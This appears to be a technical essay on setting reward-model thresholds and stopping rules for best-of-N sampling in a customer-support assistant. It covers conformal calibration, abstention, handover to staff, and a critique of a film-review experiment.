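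Pooling the scores can hide a group of prompts with a much higher risk. Suppose questions about returns make up a tenth of the hard prompts but produce all the scores above $\tau_{32}$. On average, about 0.65% of hard prompts get a passing reply, which looks right, but the rate is 6.5% for returns and zero for everything else. Iyengar found a related effect in the software test. When one correct and one incorrect fix were picked at random from all the bugs, the correct one scored higher 79% of the time. When both fixes were for the same bug, the figure was 75%. Some bugs were easier and their fixes scored higher throughout, so the pooled figure overstated how well the scoring model compares fixes for the same bug, which is the comparison best-of-N relies on.

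A larger problem is that the reward model's errors are concentrated among high-scoring answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) generated up to 512 answers to each question in a set of school mathematics problems. As the number of answers grew, the accuracy of the highest-scoring one peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, it dropped from 17.3% to 1.7%. In one problem, Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah, who does 400 pounds. One long, tidy answer halved the wrong person's load and gave Raymond 50 pounds. The reward model ranked it near the top of 1,000 answers, so a stricter threshold wouldn't have rejected it.

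Yu and colleagues reduce this effect by penalising unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. They then subtract the network's error, which is larger on unusual answers, from the score. With this penalty, accuracy on the school problems reached 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512 answers, and the laundry answer fell to 996th place. On the harder tasks, the combined score still lost 7.5 points from its peak, and ignoring the reward model worked better. A shop that subtracted such a penalty from $R$ would also move the zero, so it would have to recalibrate the pass mark.

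The threshold also needs recalibrating when the language model changes. Iyengar compared wrong answers from a larger and a smaller version of Llama 3.1. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed the larger version's wrong answers more often than the smaller version's. The difference disappeared after Iyengar adjusted each threshold so that 90% of each version's correct answers passed. Drift in the annotators' standards requires the same correction, because every $\tau_N$ is on the scale of $R$.

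### Calibrating on human labels

A developer can avoid relying on the reward model's scores by having annotators test the whole loop. It would collect prompts for which annotators rejected a sample of replies, run the loop exactly as in service, and have annotators judge whatever the loop sends. They would have few replies to judge, because a good gate sends very little on hard prompts. If the loop sends no unacceptable reply on 450 such prompts, the true rate is below 0.67% with 95% confidence. Three unacceptable replies on 300 prompts would put the upper limit at 2.6%. These limits account for the effects of repeated checks and unusually high scores without any assumption about $F$, but they apply only if the test prompts resemble those in service.

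The calculation uses an exact binomial limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies this limit to the share of accepted answers that are wrong. That share is easier to explain to a manager, but it is one minus precision, so, like precision, it depends on the mix of prompts.

If a developer tries 20 thresholds and keeps the one with the fewest errors, that threshold will look better than it is. *I-CALM* (2026) deals with this by testing thresholds in an order fixed in advance, from strict to lenient, and ending each sequence at the first threshold that fails. When it starts several sequences at different points, it divides the allowed error probability among them.

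In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) use labels to calibrate a loop that resembles Rho and Lee's. The loop generates responses one at a time, drops any whose estimated quality is too low or that resemble an earlier one too closely, and stops when the set's confidence score is high enough. The labels record which responses are good enough, for example whether a generated X-ray report matches a radiologist's findings. The method guarantees that, at a chosen rate, the set contains at least one acceptable response. If no setting can achieve this, the developer may have to give up the task. The guarantee is an average over prompts, so a shop could meet the rate overall and still miss it on questions about returns.

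Better labels don't remove the trade-off between giving wrong answers and withholding answers. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a calibrated filter with a threshold of 0.85 released answers to only two of 2,000 trivia questions. Both were correct, but a support assistant that answered one customer in a thousand would be useless. On a second set of 500 questions, the filter released only one answer, which was wrong.

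Moving the threshold helps most when the scores already separate good replies from bad ones. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) describes such a case in a model called Jev, which usually scored correct candidates above incorrect ones but accepted too many incorrect ones. If good and bad replies score nearly the same, a stricter threshold withholds good replies along with bad ones.

### What to do when nothing passes

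The easiest way to handle a failed batch is to generate another, but further attempts quickly become less likely to succeed. Suppose that each of the assistant's replies has a 50% chance of passing on 90% of questions, and no chance on the other 10%. After four failures in a row, the chance that the question belongs to the easier group has dropped from 90% to 36%, and the next reply has an 18% chance of passing. After eight failures, the next reply has a 1.7% chance. A shop with a pattern like this should stop at eight replies rather than generate the remaining 24.

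*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) works out which prompts gain most from extra attempts when many prompts share a budget. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then after $k$ planned attempts the next one adds $p(1-p)^k$ to the expected number of successes. This gain is largest at $p = 1/(k+1)$. An extra attempt adds little for prompts that are almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail, so the common practice of giving the hardest prompts the most attempts can be a mistake.

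In Bae's tests, using a related model's results on the same problems raised the share solved in the hardest set from 14% to 27%. The gain nearly vanished when the checker wrongly accepted 5% of answers, and most of the reward models Bae tried on hard problems barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Bae's conclusions concern repeated problems that can be checked automatically, whereas customers' new questions are neither repeated nor automatically checkable.

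Extra attempts can also do net harm. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four language models, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, making no attempts was best. Easy tasks succeeded within a few attempts, and on the remaining hard tasks a passing program was more likely to be wrong. At a penalty of 4, sending a passing reply is worthwhile only if at least 80% of such replies are acceptable. For the prompt with 5% acceptable replies in the earlier table, only 70% of passing replies are acceptable, so the shop would do better to stop.

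Switching to another language model helps if it can answer what the original one can't, but different models often fail on the same questions. Iyengar found that the success rates of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B on 128 mathematics problems had a correlation of 0.80, and that both models almost always failed on 38 of the problems. Mixing the two gained 1.6 percentage points, compared with about 5 if their failures had been independent. A model with access to the returns policy would be a more useful second choice than one that is just different.

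A stronger model writes fewer wrong replies, but its wrong replies may be harder to catch. On a fixed set of programming tests, 1.5% of Vicuna 7B's wrong programs passed, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' passing programs are wrong more often, which is consistent with these figures because weaker models write many more wrong programs overall. Any model the shop adds needs its own thresholds, and its replies count towards the total risk of the run.

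The team may sometimes want to ask another judge instead of writing another reply. This works only if the judges make different mistakes. Iyengar found that at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one made hardly any difference on those problems. On a set of difficult science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, the majority vote raised the share of correct submissions by up to 4.8 percentage points.

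The shop's natural action is to pass the chat to a person, because its annotators compared every reply with an answer from a colleague in about ten minutes. The customer is waiting, so the shop should hand over the chat soon after there is evidence that more replies won't help. It could also show the colleague the best few rejected replies, marked as unverified. Quach and colleagues' method suits this well because it produces a short list that probably contains an acceptable reply, and a colleague who knows the policy can find it.

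Handovers take up the colleagues' time, which can change what the zero means. If 3% of 100,000 monthly chats end without a passing reply, the shop has about 100 handovers a day. If those handovers lengthen the wait from ten minutes to a day, the old zero becomes too strict, and the shop has to hire more people or collect new judgements.

At night there may be nobody to take over the chat, so the system has to tell the customer that it found no adequate answer. It could write, "I can't confirm the deadline for opened headphones. A colleague will email you by 10 a.m." This is honest and tells the customer what happens next. Annotators should judge this message too, comparing it with the alternative available at that hour. The shop can write and check a few such messages in advance instead of letting the language model compose them, which reduces the risk of a false promise.

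## What the experiment shows and how other stopping rules compare

Rho and Lee tested their method on a small language model that finishes film reviews. A sentiment classifier and random noise stood in for the annotators, so no human chose the reject-all option. The reliability setting cut false acceptances by 70%, but it also withheld about a third of the acceptable replies. The test can't show whether the reject-all data caused the improvement.

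### The film-review test

The language model was Gemma 3 270M, which is tiny by current standards. Rho and Lee first fine-tuned it on 10,000 positive reviews from the film site IMDB, so that it learned to continue a review in a positive tone. They then gave it the opening words of 12,000 negative reviews and had it write two continuations of each.

Rho and Lee based the true reward on the classifier's estimate of the probability $p$ that a continuation was positive. They rescaled it to $2(p-0.5)$, which runs from −1 to 1, and counted anything above zero as acceptable. To simulate an annotator's choice, they added Gumbel noise to the scores of both continuations and to the score of zero for rejecting them. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

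The noise was large compared with the scores. Even when both continuations had the best possible score, the simulated annotator rejected both 16% of the time. This makes the data harder to learn from than a careful person's answers. But the noise also had exactly the form that the choice model assumes, which would not be true of any group of real annotators.

The table gives the results with a budget of 32 replies. Both of Rho and Lee's settings used two batches of 16.

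| | Best-of-32, cut-off at zero | Reliability setting | Speed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, approved | 1,539 | 1,053 | 1,510 |
| Unacceptable, approved (false acceptances) | 210 | 63 | 225 |
| Unacceptable, not approved | 177 | 336 | 192 |
| Acceptable, not approved (false rejections) | 74 | 548 | 73 |
| Precision | 88.0% | 94.3% | 87.0% |
| Recall | 95.4% | 65.7% | 95.4% |

Each column adds up to 2,000, although Rho and Lee describe a test on 1,000 prompts. Two runs per prompt would explain the difference, but the two results for each prompt wouldn't be independent, so the percentages would be less certain than if they came from 2,000 separate cases.

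There were 104 false acceptances with one reply per prompt and about twice as many with 32, which fits Rho and Lee's argument about extra candidates. The average true reward of the selected replies was also higher with 32. The count alone doesn't show that an approved reply became less trustworthy, because a larger set also makes it more likely that a good reply will pass. But a shop with a fixed number of customers would still send about twice as many bad replies and get about twice as many complaints.

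### What the stricter thresholds achieved

False acceptances fell under the reliability setting because the system withheld 884 replies instead of 251, not because the selected replies were better. By the classifier's standard, 387 of the replies that best-of-32 selected were unacceptable, compared with 399 under the reliability setting, and the mean true reward fell from 0.486 to 0.466.

On balance, the stricter thresholds held back another 486 acceptable replies and 147 unacceptable ones, or 3.3 good replies for each bad one. This is worthwhile if a bad reply does more than 3.3 times as much harm as withholding a good one. A wrong refund deadline probably does that much harm, at least while a colleague can answer in ten minutes, but a slightly dull film review doesn't.

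Withholding more replies reduces false acceptances even if the system picks them at random. If Rho and Lee had randomly dropped 633 of the replies that best-of-32 approved, about 134 false acceptances would have remained, a reduction of 36%. The reward model's scores brought the number down to 63, so they were informative, but the 70% reduction overstates their contribution.

### What the comparison leaves out

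The reliability setting differs from the baseline by checking after each batch and using higher thresholds. Rho and Lee don't report how best-of-32 performs with a single cut-off of 0.748, the threshold for the second batch. Given the same 32 replies, this simpler rule would never approve a prompt that the loop rejects, because any reply above 0.748 passes the loop after the second batch at the latest. The loop also approves some prompts whose best first-batch reply scores between 0.599 and 0.748. The higher thresholds must therefore explain nearly all of the reduction in false acceptances, while the loop saves time.

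The speed setting took 6.16 seconds on average, compared with 7.98 for best-of-32. It approved 1,735 replies, so it generated at most 43% fewer replies than best-of-32, and that assumes every approved reply came from the first batch. The time fell by only 23%, presumably because the computer generates the replies in a batch in parallel. Plain best-of-16 would be faster because it never runs a second batch. Comparing it with the speed setting would show whether the second batch improves the replies enough to justify the extra time.

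The most important missing baseline is an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. Rho and Lee could have trained one on the comparisons that had a winner and tuned its cut-off on a few hundred labelled continuations. It would have had a good chance of matching their results, because "acceptable" meant positive sentiment for every prompt. The main advantage of reject-all data is that the threshold can vary between prompts, and in this test it didn't. The results don't show whether reject-all data are very useful or add nothing to a tuned cut-off.

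The simulated annotators also never rejected two good replies out of indecision or missed a factual error, and they all applied the same fixed standard. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with people. Frick and colleagues fit their grounded model to real "both bad" votes, but it scores language models rather than individual replies. A convincing test would use human rejections on prompts with different standards and compare the two kinds of reward model at the same recall.

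### Other rules for the same decision

A developer can decide when to stop without any reject-all data. The alternative stopping rules differ mainly in how many labels they need and whether they allow sending no response.

| Rule | Data needed | What it offers | Can it send nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when another reply isn't worth its cost | Reward scores and a cost per reply | Nearly the same score for less computation | Not in its usual form |
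| Stop when more replies look harmful | Reward scores | Protection against some reward-model errors, without a guarantee | No |
| Calibrate a cut-off on labelled replies | A few hundred labels | A guaranteed average error rate | Yes |
| Train a model to abstain | Thousands of labelled answers, or pairs that include abstentions | Better choices about what to answer, without a guarantee | Yes |

### Stopping when another reply isn't worth its cost

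Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each reply as a closed box that costs something to open. In this puzzle, known as Pandora's Box, a person opens boxes one at a time and can keep the best prize found so far. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out the optimal strategy in the 1970s. For identical boxes with prize $v$ and opening cost $c$, it is to stop at the first prize of at least $\tau$, where

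$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(v-\tau,\,0)\big] = c .$$

At this value, the expected improvement from one more box exactly pays for opening it.

Suppose a reply's score is the share of the language model's replies to the same prompt that it would beat, and generating each reply subtracts 0.005 from the final score. The equation becomes $(1-\tau)^2/2 = 0.005$, so $\tau$ is 0.9. The system stops at the first reply that beats 90% of what the model would write, which takes ten replies on average.

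A live system doesn't know the distribution of scores in advance. Kalayci and colleagues start from a cautiously high estimate of $\tau$ and revise it as scores come in, and they prove a limit on how much worse this can do than Weitzman's rule. Because raw scores vary widely between prompts, they measure each reply against a high percentile of the scores for its own prompt, usually the 99th. On two datasets of chat prompts, their rule matched the reward of best-of-N with 15–35% fewer replies.

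Generating replies one at a time keeps a customer waiting. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, therefore allow only two batches and use the time taken by the first to predict the time needed for the second. If the server is slow, the system settles for a less impressive reply. They too use the share of replies that the best one so far would beat. If that share is $u$, then $N$ more replies raise it by an expected

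$$(1-u) - \frac{1-u^{N+1}}{N+1} .$$

With 16 more replies, the gain is 5.1 percentage points when $u$ is 90% but less than 0.1 points when $u$ is 99%. In simulations, the method matched the reward of best-of-N with less computing and waiting time combined. Measuring the delay helped most when delays varied widely.

Jacobson and colleagues also describe two other rules from 2026, BEACON and LAND, that stop when continuing is no longer worth a fixed penalty. BEACON updates an estimated normal distribution of the prompt's scores after each reply or batch, while LAND starts from distributions fitted to other prompts.

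Percentile rules don't need the scores to have a zero point. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves each reply's percentile unchanged, so an ordinary Bradley–Terry model is good enough. These rules save computing time, but they can't serve as safety gates, because a percentile only ranks a reply against other replies to the same prompt, and those may all be terrible. At the 14-day shop, where every reply gives the wrong deadline, the system would stop at one that beats 90% of the others and send it.

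A normalised reward could supply what they lack. In the author's own calculation, handing the customer to a colleague has a reward of zero, and generating a reply subtracts 0.05. If half the replies to a question have a reward of 1 and the rest are unacceptable, generating one adds 0.5 on average, so it's worth trying. If only 2% have a reward of 1, it adds 0.02, and the shop should hand over without generating anything. However, the system has only estimated rewards, which are least reliable for the highest-scoring replies.

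### Stopping before the bad replies take over

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain why extra replies can make best-of-N worse. Best-of-N picks a correct reply only if the highest-scoring correct reply beats the highest-scoring wrong one. A higher average score helps most in small sets, but a wider spread of scores matters more as the set grows. If correct replies score higher on average but the scores of wrong replies are more spread out, a large enough set will contain a wrong reply that beats all the correct ones.

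If both groups follow normal distributions, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$, the balance tips at roughly

$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

replies. A live system doesn't know which replies are correct. Yano and colleagues' rule therefore fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct replies. It stops once the system has generated $n^*$ replies, but only if the lower group has the wider spread and the system has generated at least 32.

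The experiment used existing sets of 10,000 answers each, covering 2,878 pairings of a language model with a mathematics or programming problem. The six reward models gave correct answers higher scores on average, but their scores for wrong answers often varied more. With the reward model most prone to this kind of failure, the stopping rule beat best-of-N on problems where more answers did harm, and it generated fewer answers. It didn't improve accuracy on problems where more answers kept helping.

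The estimate of $n^*$ is very sensitive to the standard deviations. If the means are 2 points apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.7, the turning point is about 59 replies. If the larger standard deviation is 1.5 instead, the turning point is nearly 3,000. Even with 40 replies known to be wrong, the standard error of their standard deviation would be about 0.2, so a system that has to guess which replies are wrong can easily confuse the two cases.

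The rule also always returns an answer. If all the replies give the wrong deadline, the higher-scoring group might just be the polite ones. Yano and colleagues limit their analysis to problems with checkable answers and say the method needs more study where the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

Their analysis also applies to Rho and Lee's rising thresholds. In the same example, correct replies have a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, wrong replies have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.7, and there are equal numbers of each. Of the replies that score above 2, 81% are correct, but the share falls to 71% above 4 and 45% above 5. Beyond a certain point, a stricter threshold makes an approved reply less likely to be correct. That didn't happen in the film-review test, where precision rose, but a developer can only rule it out by checking some high-scoring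 replies.

### Cut-offs calibrated on labelled replies

Conformal methods use such checks to set the cut-off. Suppose the shop runs best-of-32 on 400 past questions and its staff label each winning reply as acceptable or not. It wants no more than 5% of customers to receive an unacceptable reply. In the standard method, it picks the lowest cut-off at which the number $k$ of unacceptable replies above it satisfies

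$$\frac{k+1}{400+1} \le 0.05 ,$$

so $k$ can be at most 19. The added 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next customer's reply is a mistake. The guarantee holds for any reward model, including a Bradley–Terry one, and needs no assumption about noise. It also covers the errors that best-of-N selects for, because the staff label the winners. The new questions must come from the same mix as the old ones, though.

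The 5% is a share of all customers, including those who receive no reply. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that it's more useful to know how often the answers a model gives are correct. In Rho and Lee's reliability setting, the 63 false acceptances were 3.2% of all cases but 5.6% of the approved replies. A system that answered one customer in 100, always wrongly, would have an error rate of only 1% when measured across all customers.

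*Conformal Alignment* (2024) limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected outputs that don't meet the standard. The paper applies this to question answering and X-ray reports. For the reports, an automatic tool decided which outputs met the standard. The paper warns that the tool's scores can disagree with human evaluation and suggests trying human labels. The answers to "Would you send this reply?" in the sample instruction are labels of that kind.

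Guarantees are harder to prove if a stricter threshold can increase the risk, as in the example with two normal distributions. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* handles this by replacing the estimated risk with a monotone envelope, a curve that never changes direction as the threshold increases. Each claim in its calibration data has a factuality label and a score. Labelling every claim takes more work than giving each reply one label, but it distinguishes a reply with one invented detail from one that is wrong throughout.

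Quach and colleagues' method guarantees that a set contains an acceptable response. It can also identify phrases or sentences within a response that are each correct, with a separate guarantee. If a reply gives the right deadline but promises a free courier that doesn't exist, the shop might be able to keep the deadline and delete the promise.

Conformal calibration weakens the case for reject-all data, because it gives a safety guarantee with a few hundred labels and an ordinary reward model. But the guarantee doesn't cover how many good replies the system will withhold to meet it. With a Bradley–Terry model, a single cut-off strict enough to block wrong replies about returns may also block good ones about delivery. A normalised reward that corrects for such differences between topics would let the shop send more replies at the same error rate, but Rho and Lee's experiment doesn't measure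 this benefit.

### Training a model to abstain

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares two ways of using more labels. One trains the language model to answer or say "IDK", and the other trains a separate selector to decide whether to release the model's answer. Both aim to maximize the same score. For a threshold $\tau$, a correct answer scores $1-\tau$, a wrong answer scores $-\tau$, and abstaining scores zero. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only if the probability of being correct is above $\tau$.

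The selector was trained on 8,000 answers to 2,000 trivia questions, with each answer marked by whether it matched a reference answer. The baseline was a calibrated filter that uses the language model's own estimate of whether its answer is right. Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector raised the share of questions answered from the filter's 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Rho and Lee's reliability setting did not improve both measures, and a different cut-off on the filter's score couldn't be expected to.

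The improvement didn't carry over well to a second set of questions, where the selector beat the filter but scored worse than a system that always abstains. The selector was calibrated on the first set, so a shop that adds a new product line should expect to collect new labels. Training the language model itself gave no consistent gain in 12 runs, but each run used only 504 questions, so this is weak evidence against the approach.

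Legal work has a clearer standard for abstaining, because a lawyer shouldn't state a rule that the documents don't support. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) paired each of 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria with six sets of passages, three of which lacked the evidence needed to answer. Four language models wrote 2,400 responses, and another labelled them. When the evidence was missing, an abstention ranked above any attempt to answer.

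The resulting 1,220 preference pairs have no reject-all option, and abstentions are treated as ordinary candidate responses. If two language models both invented an answer to an unanswerable question, Franzone and colleagues treated the pair as a tie and discarded it, so their dataset, like NVIDIA's, omits the cases in which both responses fail. An abstention can still be preferred to either response, so the reward model could learn that giving no answer is sometimes best.

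Training reward models on these pairs together with general ones raised the share of such pairs they ranked correctly by up to 25.6 percentage points. Models trained mainly on Victorian law also improved by 16.2 points on questions about American housing law. The main test has only 156 pairs, and no human labelled them. When three other language models labelled the same responses, 91.7% of the preferences stayed the same and 1.2% reversed. The results concern rankings, so they don't show how often a system using these reward models would abstain correctly.

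Response length can distort this kind of training. Franzone and colleagues score a response by the probability that the trained language model would write it. Summing the log probabilities of the words penalises long responses, so a one-line refusal may score higher just because it is short. In the legal test, they divided this sum by the response's length and added pairs with more balanced lengths, which substantially improved the results.

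Using an abstention as a candidate suggests a cheap way to get an acceptability threshold from an ordinary reward model. The shop could write a fixed message $y_0$, such as "I'm not sure, so I'll check with a colleague", and calculate

$$R(x,y) \approx r(x,y) - r(x,y_0) .$$

Subtracting the handover message's score from a reply's score cancels any constant that the Bradley–Terry model adds to the scores for a prompt. A positive difference means that annotators would probably prefer the reply to the handover message. The training data would have to include many comparisons between that message and both good and bad replies. The zero would also depend on the message's wording, because annotators judge its tone as well as the handover it promises. As with a learned zero, the shop would have to require a larger margin when it generates more replies.
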